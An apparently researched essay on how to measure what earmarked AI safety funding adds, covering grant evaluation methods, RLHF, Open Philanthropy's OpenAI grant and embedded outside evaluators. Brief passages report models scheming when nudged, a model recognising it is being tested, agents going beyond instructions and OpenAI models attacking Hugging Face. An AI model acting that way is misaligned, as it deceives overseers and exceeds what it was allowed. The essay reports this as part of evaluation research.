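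Decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738) were among the most common keywords in the papers they found. Fuzzy systems, which use rules with vague categories such as "rather hot", date from the 1960s. Some of the authors had surely worked on such methods for years before anybody called the subject AI safety. Their papers may be good research on AI that people can understand, but a search for today's safety terms would count them as growth in the field even if the authors had changed only their vocabulary.

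Research on a safety idea is also hard to count once the idea becomes standard practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research and is now a standard way to train chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the fact that it stopped being a safety topic. The 2025 figure is more than twice the number of safety papers of every kind at that year's conferences. Counting all of these preprints would credit safety research with a lot of ordinary product development, but excluding them all would undercount safety research by dropping an idea once everybody uses it.

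Another approach is to ask why a paper exists. In a discussion of the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an earlier collection of papers on the safety of transformative AI, one of the compilers thinks highly of some papers by Dan Hendrycks but would now leave them out, because they would probably exist even "in a world where no research is motivated by the safety of transformative AI". This is close to a test of additionality, but the compiler has to guess the answer for each paper, and the test concerns researchers' motives, which may have nothing to do with who paid them.

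### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Economists have a better way to estimate what a grant adds, called regression discontinuity. It can be used when reviewers score applications and the funder pays for the best ones until the money runs out. Winners are on average better than losers, so comparing all of them would overstate the grant's effect. But applicants just above and just below the cutoff are usually about equally good, so any large difference that later appears between them is probably due to the grant.

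Funders don't always follow the scores exactly. Some applicants just above the line get nothing, and some just below it get money because an official likes the project. The calculation allows for this:

effect of a grant = (average papers just above the line − average papers just below) ÷ (share funded just above − share funded just below)

Suppose applicants just above the funding cutoff later publish an average of 14.6 papers each, and those just below it publish 14.0. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second received grants, a 60-percentage-point difference in the share funded produced 0.6 extra papers per applicant. Each grant therefore added an average of one paper (0.6 ÷ 0.6).

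Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used a more elaborate version of this method in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led on average to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

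Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that researchers who lose an NIH grant often find money elsewhere. The study therefore measures the difference made by this particular grant, which is usually what a donor wants to know. It understates the difference between having research money and having none, because the comparison group had money too. The result doesn't mean that medical research is useless or that a paper costs $1.7 million to produce.

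The result may not apply to AI safety in 2015. A medical researcher who lost an NIH grant could approach other agencies and charities. Applicants rejected by the Future of Life Institute could have returned to other subjects, but they had few other places to get money for the same idea because alignment was still on the academic fringe. In 2026, a researcher with a good proposal on interpretability can try several foundations, the British government and AI companies. Losing one grant therefore probably matters less now, and grants are more likely to replace money that researchers would have found elsewhere.

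Counting papers per person can also hide the effect of losing a grant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. Among those who continued to apply for or receive NIH grants, the two groups published about the same number of papers over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who had missed out were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. But a narrow miss was associated with a more than 10% chance of disappearing from the NIH system permanently. For a young field trying to keep people, those departures could matter more than the number of papers.

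More money doesn't seem to make papers much better either. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) finds that laboratories with more NIH funding publish more, but the average citation rate of their papers, adjusted for field, hardly changes. So even a careful estimate of how many papers the money added is only a start. A safety funder might learn more by checking whether anyone used the results.

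### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Earmarked funding is meant to move some scientists to a neglected subject, not just help them write more papers on what they already study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs, using calls in which the NIH sets money aside for a stated topic. Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, so these calls are a good test of how scientists respond to earmarked money.

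Myers compared the text of each call with the scientists' earlier publications, using software that gave a high score to texts that shared rare terms and used them often. A virologist's papers and a call for research on the same virus would score highly. Myers then checked whether each scientist had applied to each call. Scientists applied in about one in 1,800 of the 20.2 million scientist-call pairs.

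The statistical model weighs two attractions, the amount of money in the call and its closeness to the scientist's past work. Myers defines the elasticity of science as the ratio between them:

change of topic per extra unit of money = (effect of money on the chance of applying) ÷ (effect of closeness on the chance of applying)

In one version, which allows for how much competition scientists expected, an extra standard deviation of money raised the chance of applying by 4.1 in 10,000. (A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies.) An extra standard deviation of closeness raised it by 17.5 in 10,000, more than four times as much. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

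Scientists would want about four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year. Myers's appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates how small this change of topic is, using a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The change is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

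The NIH paid far less than four times as much. According to the appendix, first-year awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than comparable ordinary awards, or about 22% larger when the same scientist had received both kinds. Premiums that small presumably attracted mostly scientists who were already close to the topic. Myers also finds that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

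*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary of Myers's draft, adds that many scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended. The abstract of the final article doesn't repeat this claim, so it deserves less weight than the figures on applications. If it is right, a targeted call can produce several years of papers on a subject, and many of the scientists may still leave that subject when the funding ends.

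Many of the 2015 AI safety projects received about $60,000 a year. By Myers's figures, that is far too little to get an established scientist to switch even to a closely related topic, which fits Open Philanthropy's worry that some grantees were continuing their old work. The NIH figures probably exaggerate the cost for AI, though, because a computer scientist can often start on a new topic with the same computers, while a biologist may need new equipment worth over $100,000. The NIH topics may also have been ones scientists particularly disliked, since NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio.

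It costs funders less to draw students into safety research because students have less invested in another subject. That is a fair argument for fellowships and programmes like MATS, although students who apply to MATS have usually chosen safety already. Many established researchers have since moved to safety without any grant that shows up in the conference count. Once a subject becomes popular, people get jobs, citations and students from working on it, and funders no longer have to pay them to switch.

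Myers's text comparison could help to detect relabelling. An evaluator would compare each grantee's proposal with their papers from before the grant and their papers from during and after it. If the proposal differs from the earlier papers but the later papers resemble them, the researcher probably described old work in the funder's terms. If the later papers resemble the proposal, the grant may have changed what the researcher did. Because the method compares vocabulary, it would miss a researcher who kept using safety terms throughout, so somebody would still have to read a sample of the papers.

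### A test for an AI safety programme

No AI safety funder appears to have published a comparison of applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. This is not unusual among research funders. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, complains that even the NIH, which has successfully funded other people's experiments for decades, has yet to embrace experiments on its own methods.

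The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme illustrates how funded and unfunded projects could be compared. About 300 teams applied and 37 won. Open Philanthropy's contribution allowed the programme to fund about eight projects that would otherwise have missed out, and the natural comparison is between those projects and the eight ranked just below them. Comparing all 37 winners with the 263 or so teams that lost would be unfair, because the reviewers thought most of the losing applications were clearly weaker.

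Somebody with the reviewers' ranking could look up all 16 lead researchers and record who has worked on AI safety since, what they published and who paid for it. If a rejected applicant did the same project with NSF money, that would be evidence of displacement. The search should be equally thorough for both groups, since funded researchers are easier to find on a funder's website.

Sixteen people are too few for a firm answer. If five of the eight winners and three of the eight losers were still in the field, the grants would seem to have raised retention by 25 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 47 points either way, so the true effect could be very large or negative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, an evaluator would need about 97 people on each side of the funding line. An evaluator could learn more from the 2015 data by using the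 scores of all 300 applicants, but would have to assume that a trend among clearly strong and clearly weak applicants also holds near the line.

A larger sample would require combining several rounds or programmes. MATS had 292 alumni before 2025, so it could probably find enough applicants it narrowly accepted or rejected if it has kept its selection records. A big grant programme could also draw lots among its borderline applicants. If reviewers can't separate 60 proposals and there is money for 30, a lottery is hardly less fair than choosing by tiny differences in scores, and it makes the funded and unfunded groups comparable.

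Even a large study of this kind would measure only the effect of one more grant. It couldn't show what would happen if the whole programme disappeared, because all the winners would then be competing for the remaining money. It would also reveal little about the strongest applicants, who might have produced the best work or had the least trouble finding another funder.

IFP, an American think tank, has said that government agencies would need application data, review scores and records of later publications for such studies, and would have to protect applicants' privacy. Britain is better placed than most countries to do these studies because in 2024 it set up a Metascience Unit that runs experiments on how to fund science. The unit is part of UKRI, which funded the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

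Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, finds most of its grants through its own staff, so it often has no ranked list of proposals and no clear cutoff for funding. It could still record the proposals it nearly funded, then check after three years whether the work had happened anyway and who had paid for it. Its decisions would be harder to compare than reviewers' scores, but even a few dozen cases would give it better evidence of how much research its money added than a list of successful grants would.

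## Whether frontier developers use the results

Extra research makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it. The people best placed to do so work for frontier developers, because they decide how to train the most capable models and when to release them. A funder can claim to have changed what a developer does if there is evidence for four links:

- Funding: earmarked money paid for the work.
- Result: the work produced something usable, such as a training method, a test or a finding.
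- Adoption: a developer used it.
- Decision: using it changed what the developer did, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

Suppose a foundation pays a university group to write a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI runs it before every release. OpenAI has adopted the test, but if it would release the model with the same safeguards whatever the score, the test hasn't affected its decision. If OpenAI wrote the test itself, the test isn't a result of public or philanthropic funding, even if a bad score leads the company to cancel a release. A developer that only donates to a grant fund, as OpenAI has to Britain's Alignment Project, hasn't adopted any research results yet.

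The table grades each case by how far public documents trace the chain of links that starts with funding. Companies keep many decisions private, so a low grade may reflect only missing evidence.

| Case | Last supported link | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | None | No earmarked grant appears to have paid for the main paper |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Funding | The foundation hasn't shown what its board seat changed |
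| Outside tests for dangerous abilities | Adoption | The tests have influenced safety documents, but their effect on releases is unclear |
| Interpretability | None for the best-known work | Companies paid for most of it themselves |

### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely used product of safety research. Its best-known early paper is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017).

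Instead of two chatbot answers, people compared two clips of software in action, each a second or two long. The model that predicted their choices did so by giving each clip a score:

chance that a person prefers clip A = exp(A's score) ÷ (exp(A's score) + exp(B's score))

Here exp means about 2.718 raised to the power of the score. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, while scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give 73%. People kept comparing new clips as the software improved.

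With 700 comparisons, the software did nearly as well on simulated robot tasks as software trained on the true score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. But with real human feedback, the software never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had six authors, three at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. They thank both companies for a supportive research environment and mention no grant. In March 2017, three months before the paper came out, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI could spend that money on anything, so a little of it may have gone towards the authors' salaries, but the project was presumably well under way by then. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 human comparisons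 cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The main cost must have been the researchers' time, which their employers were already paying for.

Christiano and Russell both held grants from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, and Russell helped develop a framework that Christiano and colleagues say could include their method, but this does not show that a grant paid for the 2017 research. The basic approach came from other academics, who had tried it on much simpler tasks in 2012 and 2014. The new paper's main contribution was to make it work with deep networks.

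OpenAI later used human feedback to make language models follow instructions, and other developers adopted the method for their chatbots. This clearly changed how they decided to train their main products. But without evidence that they funded the original research, donors can't count this change as a result of their grants. At most, they can say that they supported some of the people involved early on.

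### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, but expected to gain more from a partnership with OpenAI than from the work its money would pay for (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member took on oversight of its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research, more analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

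Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce risks. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but it's much harder to tell whether a board seat gave the foundation any lasting influence.

The grant could also have done considerable harm to safety. Open Philanthropy itself described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing AI. So unless OpenAI changed how it divided its budget, most of a grant meant to reduce AI's risks supported work to make AI more capable. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so it would probably have survived without the grant, though it might have had to raise more funds sooner.

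Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That fits the foundation's technical safety grants, which totaled only about $8 million for 2015 and 2016 together. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. If so, Open Philanthropy got its board seat partly in exchange for its endorsement, which OpenAI could use to reassure recruits and other donors.

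OpenAI and Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They may have helped the two organisations cooperate, but they were also a good reason to have somebody else judge whether the partnership had worked.

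Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. Its first follow-up question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". An answer would help show whether the grant affected the company's decisions, but Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published one. The public evidence establishes only that the foundation paid for a board seat and received it. Karnofsky may well have influenced decisions that nobody wrote down, since a board member can talk colleagues out of a bad plan before it reaches a vote.

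### Outside tests for dangerous abilities

The case for earmarked funding is stronger for groups that test developers' models. METR measures, among other things, how well models can work without human help. Apollo Research, which started in 2023 with philanthropic support, tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Charities and governments have therefore paid for work that developers now use.

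One of METR's main results is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half the tasks that take a person two hours. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested six leading models in December 2024 and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal.

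Developers have used both groups' work repeatedly. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these included METR's time-horizon test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among the testers of its o3 model. They had access to early versions and to those OpenAI was considering for launch. OpenAI reports such findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, so it decides which findings appear there.

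By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including ones they hadn't released, and to the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This is much stronger evidence of adoption than exists for DARPA's Explainable AI programme, whose surviving toolkit mainly serves the Pentagon.

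#### Did the tests change anything?

The best-documented change is to a safety report from February 2026, in which Anthropic made an argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

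A company that revises its reasoning after outside criticism is taking the critic seriously. But Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and a better explanation of a risk doesn't necessarily make the model safer. The criticism would have to lead to a new safeguard, or a change to the next model's release, to improve safety.

Apollo came closer to affecting a release in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version instead. But Anthropic's staff had seen similar problems in early versions, so they might have made the same changes without Apollo.

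Some developers have also promised to base their decisions on test results. For instance, if a model could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon, the company would have to add particular protections before releasing it. Berger and Oehlsen credit METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with developing these "if-then" policies. The policies may be the most important thing that funded evaluators helped to create. But so many organisations contributed that it's hard to say what the grants added, and Berger and Oehlsen list the policies among valuable work that their foundation only partly funded.

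#### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR staff work in its offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

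OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a venture-backed interpretability company).

| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in set categories |
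| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | The same |
| OpenAI | METR and Goodfire | Within an agreed scope | The same |

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report, says Anthropic can redact information such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was there. This is a useful check, because it would embarrass Anthropic if METR announced that the company had hidden something for no good reason. But readers still couldn't judge the dispute for themselves, and some of the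 best evidence of danger may come from details that a competitor could copy.

OpenAI's terms give it more control over timing. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI wanted evaluators to allow time to fix problems before publishing them. That makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the problem were a reason not to release a model, a long enough delay could keep the public from hearing about it until after the launch. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include a procedure for settling disputes.

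Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. It will check whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

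Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes its choice of credible evaluators and notes that it invited them voluntarily. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

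The grants alone didn't persuade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI made these arrangements after a run of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and, IT之家 reports, needed to convince investors that safety problems wouldn't disrupt the sale. Under this pressure, the companies would probably have brought in someone anyway.

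Frontier developers could choose METR and Apollo because donors had already supported those groups for years. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR helped investigate and went through thousands of logs. A developer can pay a consulting firm for similar work, but that firm would then depend on the developer's money. Earmarked funding seems to have supported independent evaluation that developers' own budgets couldn't easily have replaced.

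### Interpretability

Much of the best-known interpretability research came from companies. Chris Olah and colleagues published their "Circuits" work on image-recognition networks in 2020, when Olah was at OpenAI, and he continued the research with language models at Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. The same year, Google DeepMind released free tools for finding such patterns in its own open models.

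The genealogy dataset has a striking figure on this. It puts scientific attention to interpretability at about 37 times what the topic's $1.04 million in grants would predict. "Attention" here means the number of preprints that match certain search terms, and the calculation is:

attention ratio = preprints on the topic ÷ (average preprints per dollar × dollars granted to the topic)

The search found about 1,220 interpretability preprints from 2020 to 2025, 37 times the roughly 33 that $1.04 million would have produced at the average rate.

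The ratio of 37 depends heavily on the $1.04 million figure, which is almost certainly too low. The dataset contains another $83.6 million that it doesn't assign to any research topic, including general funding for technical safety. If just $5 million of this went to interpretability, the ratio would fall to about six. Small grants that the dataset missed would lower it further.

The average is also misleading. The dataset counts the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes as money for testing models, but those budgets cover much more than writing preprints. Including them lowers the average number of preprints per dollar, which makes interpretability look unusually productive. The figure of 37 is far too precise to rely on.

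Comparing preprints with grants alone leaves out most of the research's funders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid their own researchers, and universities paid many of the others. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire in a single round, about 48 times the total value of the grants in the dataset.

Anthropic uses interpretability when it examines its models. In 2026 it described a way of turning a model's internal activity into readable text. When its staff applied this to Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations. This is a reason to put less trust in good test results. Anthropic developed the method itself, so the finding is evidence that interpretability is useful, but it doesn't show that grants were necessary.

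Grants have supported smaller groups, such as Timaeus, and helped train people whom companies later hired. Those grants may have sped up some of the research. But there is no well-documented case of a developer changing a release because of an interpretability method it took from a grant-funded group.

### What citations can show

The largest comparison of developers' safety research with that of universities is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six leading American universities. The universities produced about twice as many papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. These counts do not settle whether developers use the results of publicly or philanthropically funded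 research.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the citations. This prevents a company from getting full credit for a paper because it employed one of 30 authors. But the study sorts papers by employer and doesn't record who paid for them. It also leaves out independent non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, so it can't compare company-funded safety research with grant-funded research.

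A few papers can greatly change the citation totals. The study by Strauss and colleagues appears to have missed OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The study counts 17,709 citations for OpenAI's generative AI research of all kinds, and including that paper would have raised the total by almost three quarters.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* examines funding directly, but for AI research in general and only up to 2022. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number of papers that each have at least that many citations) divided by its total number of papers. The h-index was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with public or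 non-profit funding.

A company-funded paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or non-profit money needed 893. Large groups of papers also tend to do worse on this measure, because doubling the number of papers usually doesn't double the h-index. The median citation count is a fairer comparison, and it is still highest for company-funded papers, at 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none.

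*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* also describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, because this research cites other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favour their own groups even more. The study also treats a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%, so funding type explains very little of the difference in citations between papers.

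Companies' papers may be cited more partly because more people notice them. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that papers with company authors received more citations and considerably more attention online. A company can announce a paper to millions of customers, and researchers may cite it because the model it describes is widely used.

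Even a perfect citation count would be a poor measure of what developers do, because engineers can use a method without citing it and researchers may cite a method to criticize it as useless. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards from their data, and OpenAI reports many of the outside tests it has used in those documents. METR and Apollo could have affected all of them without adding a citation to the count.

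### When safety work helps to sell the product

Developers have most reason to adopt safety research when it improves their products. Critics can therefore argue that this research also speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Human feedback, for example, made language models much better at following instructions, which helped turn them into popular products. The income and publicity helped developers build more powerful models. Strauss and colleagues say that applied alignment research helped bring Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence.

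The commercial value was only partly accidental. In the 2017 experiments, people taught software to do things that nobody knew how to specify, such as the backflip. A better way to tell a system what to do will often make it both safer and more capable. Outside tests can also have some commercial value, because a long time horizon helps advertise a model even if METR intended the measurement as a warning.

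Berger and Oehlsen reply that safety is itself a form of progress because it can make a technology more useful, help the public accept it, and prevent a disaster that would halt progress. This fits their point about companies' weak commercial incentives only if the two claims apply to different research. If a method makes a chatbot much easier to sell, a developer has a strong reason to pay for it, and a foundation should probably spend its money on something else.

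The reply also doesn't address timing. Someone who thinks the world needs another ten years to prepare for very capable AI won't be reassured that a method makes the technology more useful. They would want to know whether it reduces the risk enough to make up for the preparation time lost. Nobody has measured either effect for human feedback, and it's unclear how anyone could. Without it, developers might have taken another year to find a different way to make chatbots helpful, or they might have released models that were just as capable and harder to control.

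This objection is much stronger against the $30 million for OpenAI than against the funding of human feedback research. If earmarked money didn't pay for the 2017 paper, donors don't deserve much blame for its commercial effects, whereas Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI knowing that most of the organisation's work was on advancing AI. The objection is weakest against independent testing, which benefits developers mostly by letting them show that somebody else has looked for problems.

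## What studies of other targeted research programmes found

Governments set aside research money for particular goals long before anyone did so for AI safety, and scholars have had decades to study the lasting results of some of those programmes. Many were mission-oriented, meaning that public research funding was directed at a stated goal rather than at whatever researchers proposed. OECD's *Mission-oriented innovation* also gives a broader definition, about reforming the public sector, but the dispute relevant to AI safety is about research.

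### The argument about missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato helped make missions popular with governments. Economists usually justify public research funding as a way to correct market failures, such as companies spending too little on basic research because rivals can use the results without paying. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (Mazzucato, 2018), she argues that governments can do more than this. If a government commits itself to a goal for many years, companies can see where demand is likely to grow and may invest their own money. A public grant would then bring in private money that nobody would otherwise have spent, which is the reverse of displacement.

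Mazzucato argues that a mission should have a precise goal with intermediate targets, so that people can check on progress. Officials should support many projects instead of betting on a single company. She expects some projects to fail and doesn't want the government to punish researchers for good-faith failures. The Moon landing needed new work on textiles and nutrition as well as aeronautics. Her modern example is Germany's move to renewable energy, which she says pushed the steel industry to use less material.

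By this standard, "make AI safe" is too vague to be a mission. A funder could instead set a three-year goal of detecting nine out of ten models that deliberately underperform on tests. Few of the earmarked programmes have set a target that precise, though TrojAI came close with its sealed tests.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo may also be misleading models. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, support strong public technology policy but call it wrongheaded to base climate research on either project. In both, the government was effectively the only customer. NASA both paid for the rockets and flew them, so nobody had to persuade other buyers to adopt them.

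Climate technology has to appeal to power companies, carmakers and dairy farmers around the world, most of whom will spend their own money. Each compares a new machine of uncertain reliability with an old one that already works. Mowery and colleagues conclude that research funding isn't enough without policies that make people want the results, such as a carbon tax or subsidies for early buyers. Early use also improves a technology, because users find its faults. French and British researchers had prototype computer networks by the early 1970s, but the American one was larger and connected a wider range of institutions, which sped up the development of new uses.

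Mazzucato accepts much of this. She reproduces a comparison in which spreading the results is unimportant for older defence and nuclear missions but a central goal for newer environmental ones. She is more confident than her critics that governments can manage the newer missions.

AI safety falls somewhere between Apollo and climate change. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a new safety method needs far fewer adopters than a new kind of engine does. But these companies are private and will compare the method with what they already use. A method that slows a model down or makes it less helpful will be at a disadvantage, much as early electric cars were against petrol cars.

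#### The critics' evidence

Other scholars doubt that missions work at all. In *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State*, Wennberg and Sandström (2022) complain that European governments adopted Mazzucato's ideas when hardly anyone had evaluated a mission. Their book argues for general measures, such as removing barriers that protect established companies. One chapter finds that targeted research grants had no statistically significant effect on the staff numbers, turnover or profit of the small and medium-sized companies that received them. Another reports that most evaluations of Swedish innovation policy are positive but that few measured any effects.

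A later volume on moonshots includes a review of 49 missions. In *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice*, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) report that researchers had judged 33% of them successful. None of those favourable judgements considered the mission's cost or what else the money could have funded.

Henrekson and colleagues also think that officials rarely know enough to design a mission well and that established interests tend to take missions over. They cite research on "subsidy entrepreneurs", companies that repeatedly win government grants and tend to be less productive than others. A laboratory that rewrites the same proposal for every new AI safety fund would be doing something similar.

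Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The volume's three detailed case studies, on American homelessness policy, foreign aid for nation-building and Brazilian shipbuilding, are all of failures, and none was mainly a research programme. A success rate of one in three might also be very good for risky research, if the successes were large enough. The lack of cost comparisons is a more serious problem, but it only means that nobody knows whether those missions were worth the money.

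The critics' preferred alternative fits AI safety badly. The introduction to *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) recommends rules that let entrepreneurs compete on equal terms and try out many ideas. Competing companies will try many ways to make a chatbot more useful, but they have little reason to work on a safety problem that no customer will pay them to solve.

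It is still an open question how to measure the returns on research spending and how to establish what would have happened without it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) included both among the foundational questions in a research agenda it published in June. A few studies of very large programmes have made some progress on both.

### American research contracts in the Second World War

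In June 1940, leading American scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. A year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before then, the government had hardly ever paid outsiders for research, except in agriculture. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put OSRD's research spending at over $536 million, more than $9 billion in today's money. The agency funded work on radar, rockets and penicillin, as well as early research on atomic fission, which the army later took over as the Manhattan Project.

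The agency chose its problems together with the armed forces. Vannevar Bush, who ran it, insisted that every project help win the war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. On the most important and uncertain problems, the agency paid several teams to try different approaches at once. It also built factories before it knew whether a product would work, and sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use radar.

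Gross and Sampat measured the long-term effects in a separate study, "America, Jump-Started" (2023). They traced the patents from OSRD contracts and compared American counties that had received more and less of this work in a given technology, before and after the war. The counties with more wartime research later produced more patents in the same technologies and gained more high-technology companies and jobs. The difference lasted until at least the 1970s. This is some of the best evidence that a brief period of targeted funding can have effects decades after it ends.

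The comparison isn't as clean as an experiment, because the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) gave its contracts to the strongest laboratories it could find, and ten states received 90% of the money. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose radar laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak, might well have pulled ahead without the war. But the OSRD chose laboratories that could work quickly, rather than for their prospects in peacetime, which makes the comparison more believable. Military spending also continued during the Cold War, so the wartime contracts can't account for all of what these places achieved later.

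Patents and jobs are poor measures of safety. A region could gain hundreds of AI safety start-ups without the most capable models becoming any safer. The study is more useful as evidence about field-building, because it shows that people and companies can keep working on a subject after the emergency that brought them to it has ended.

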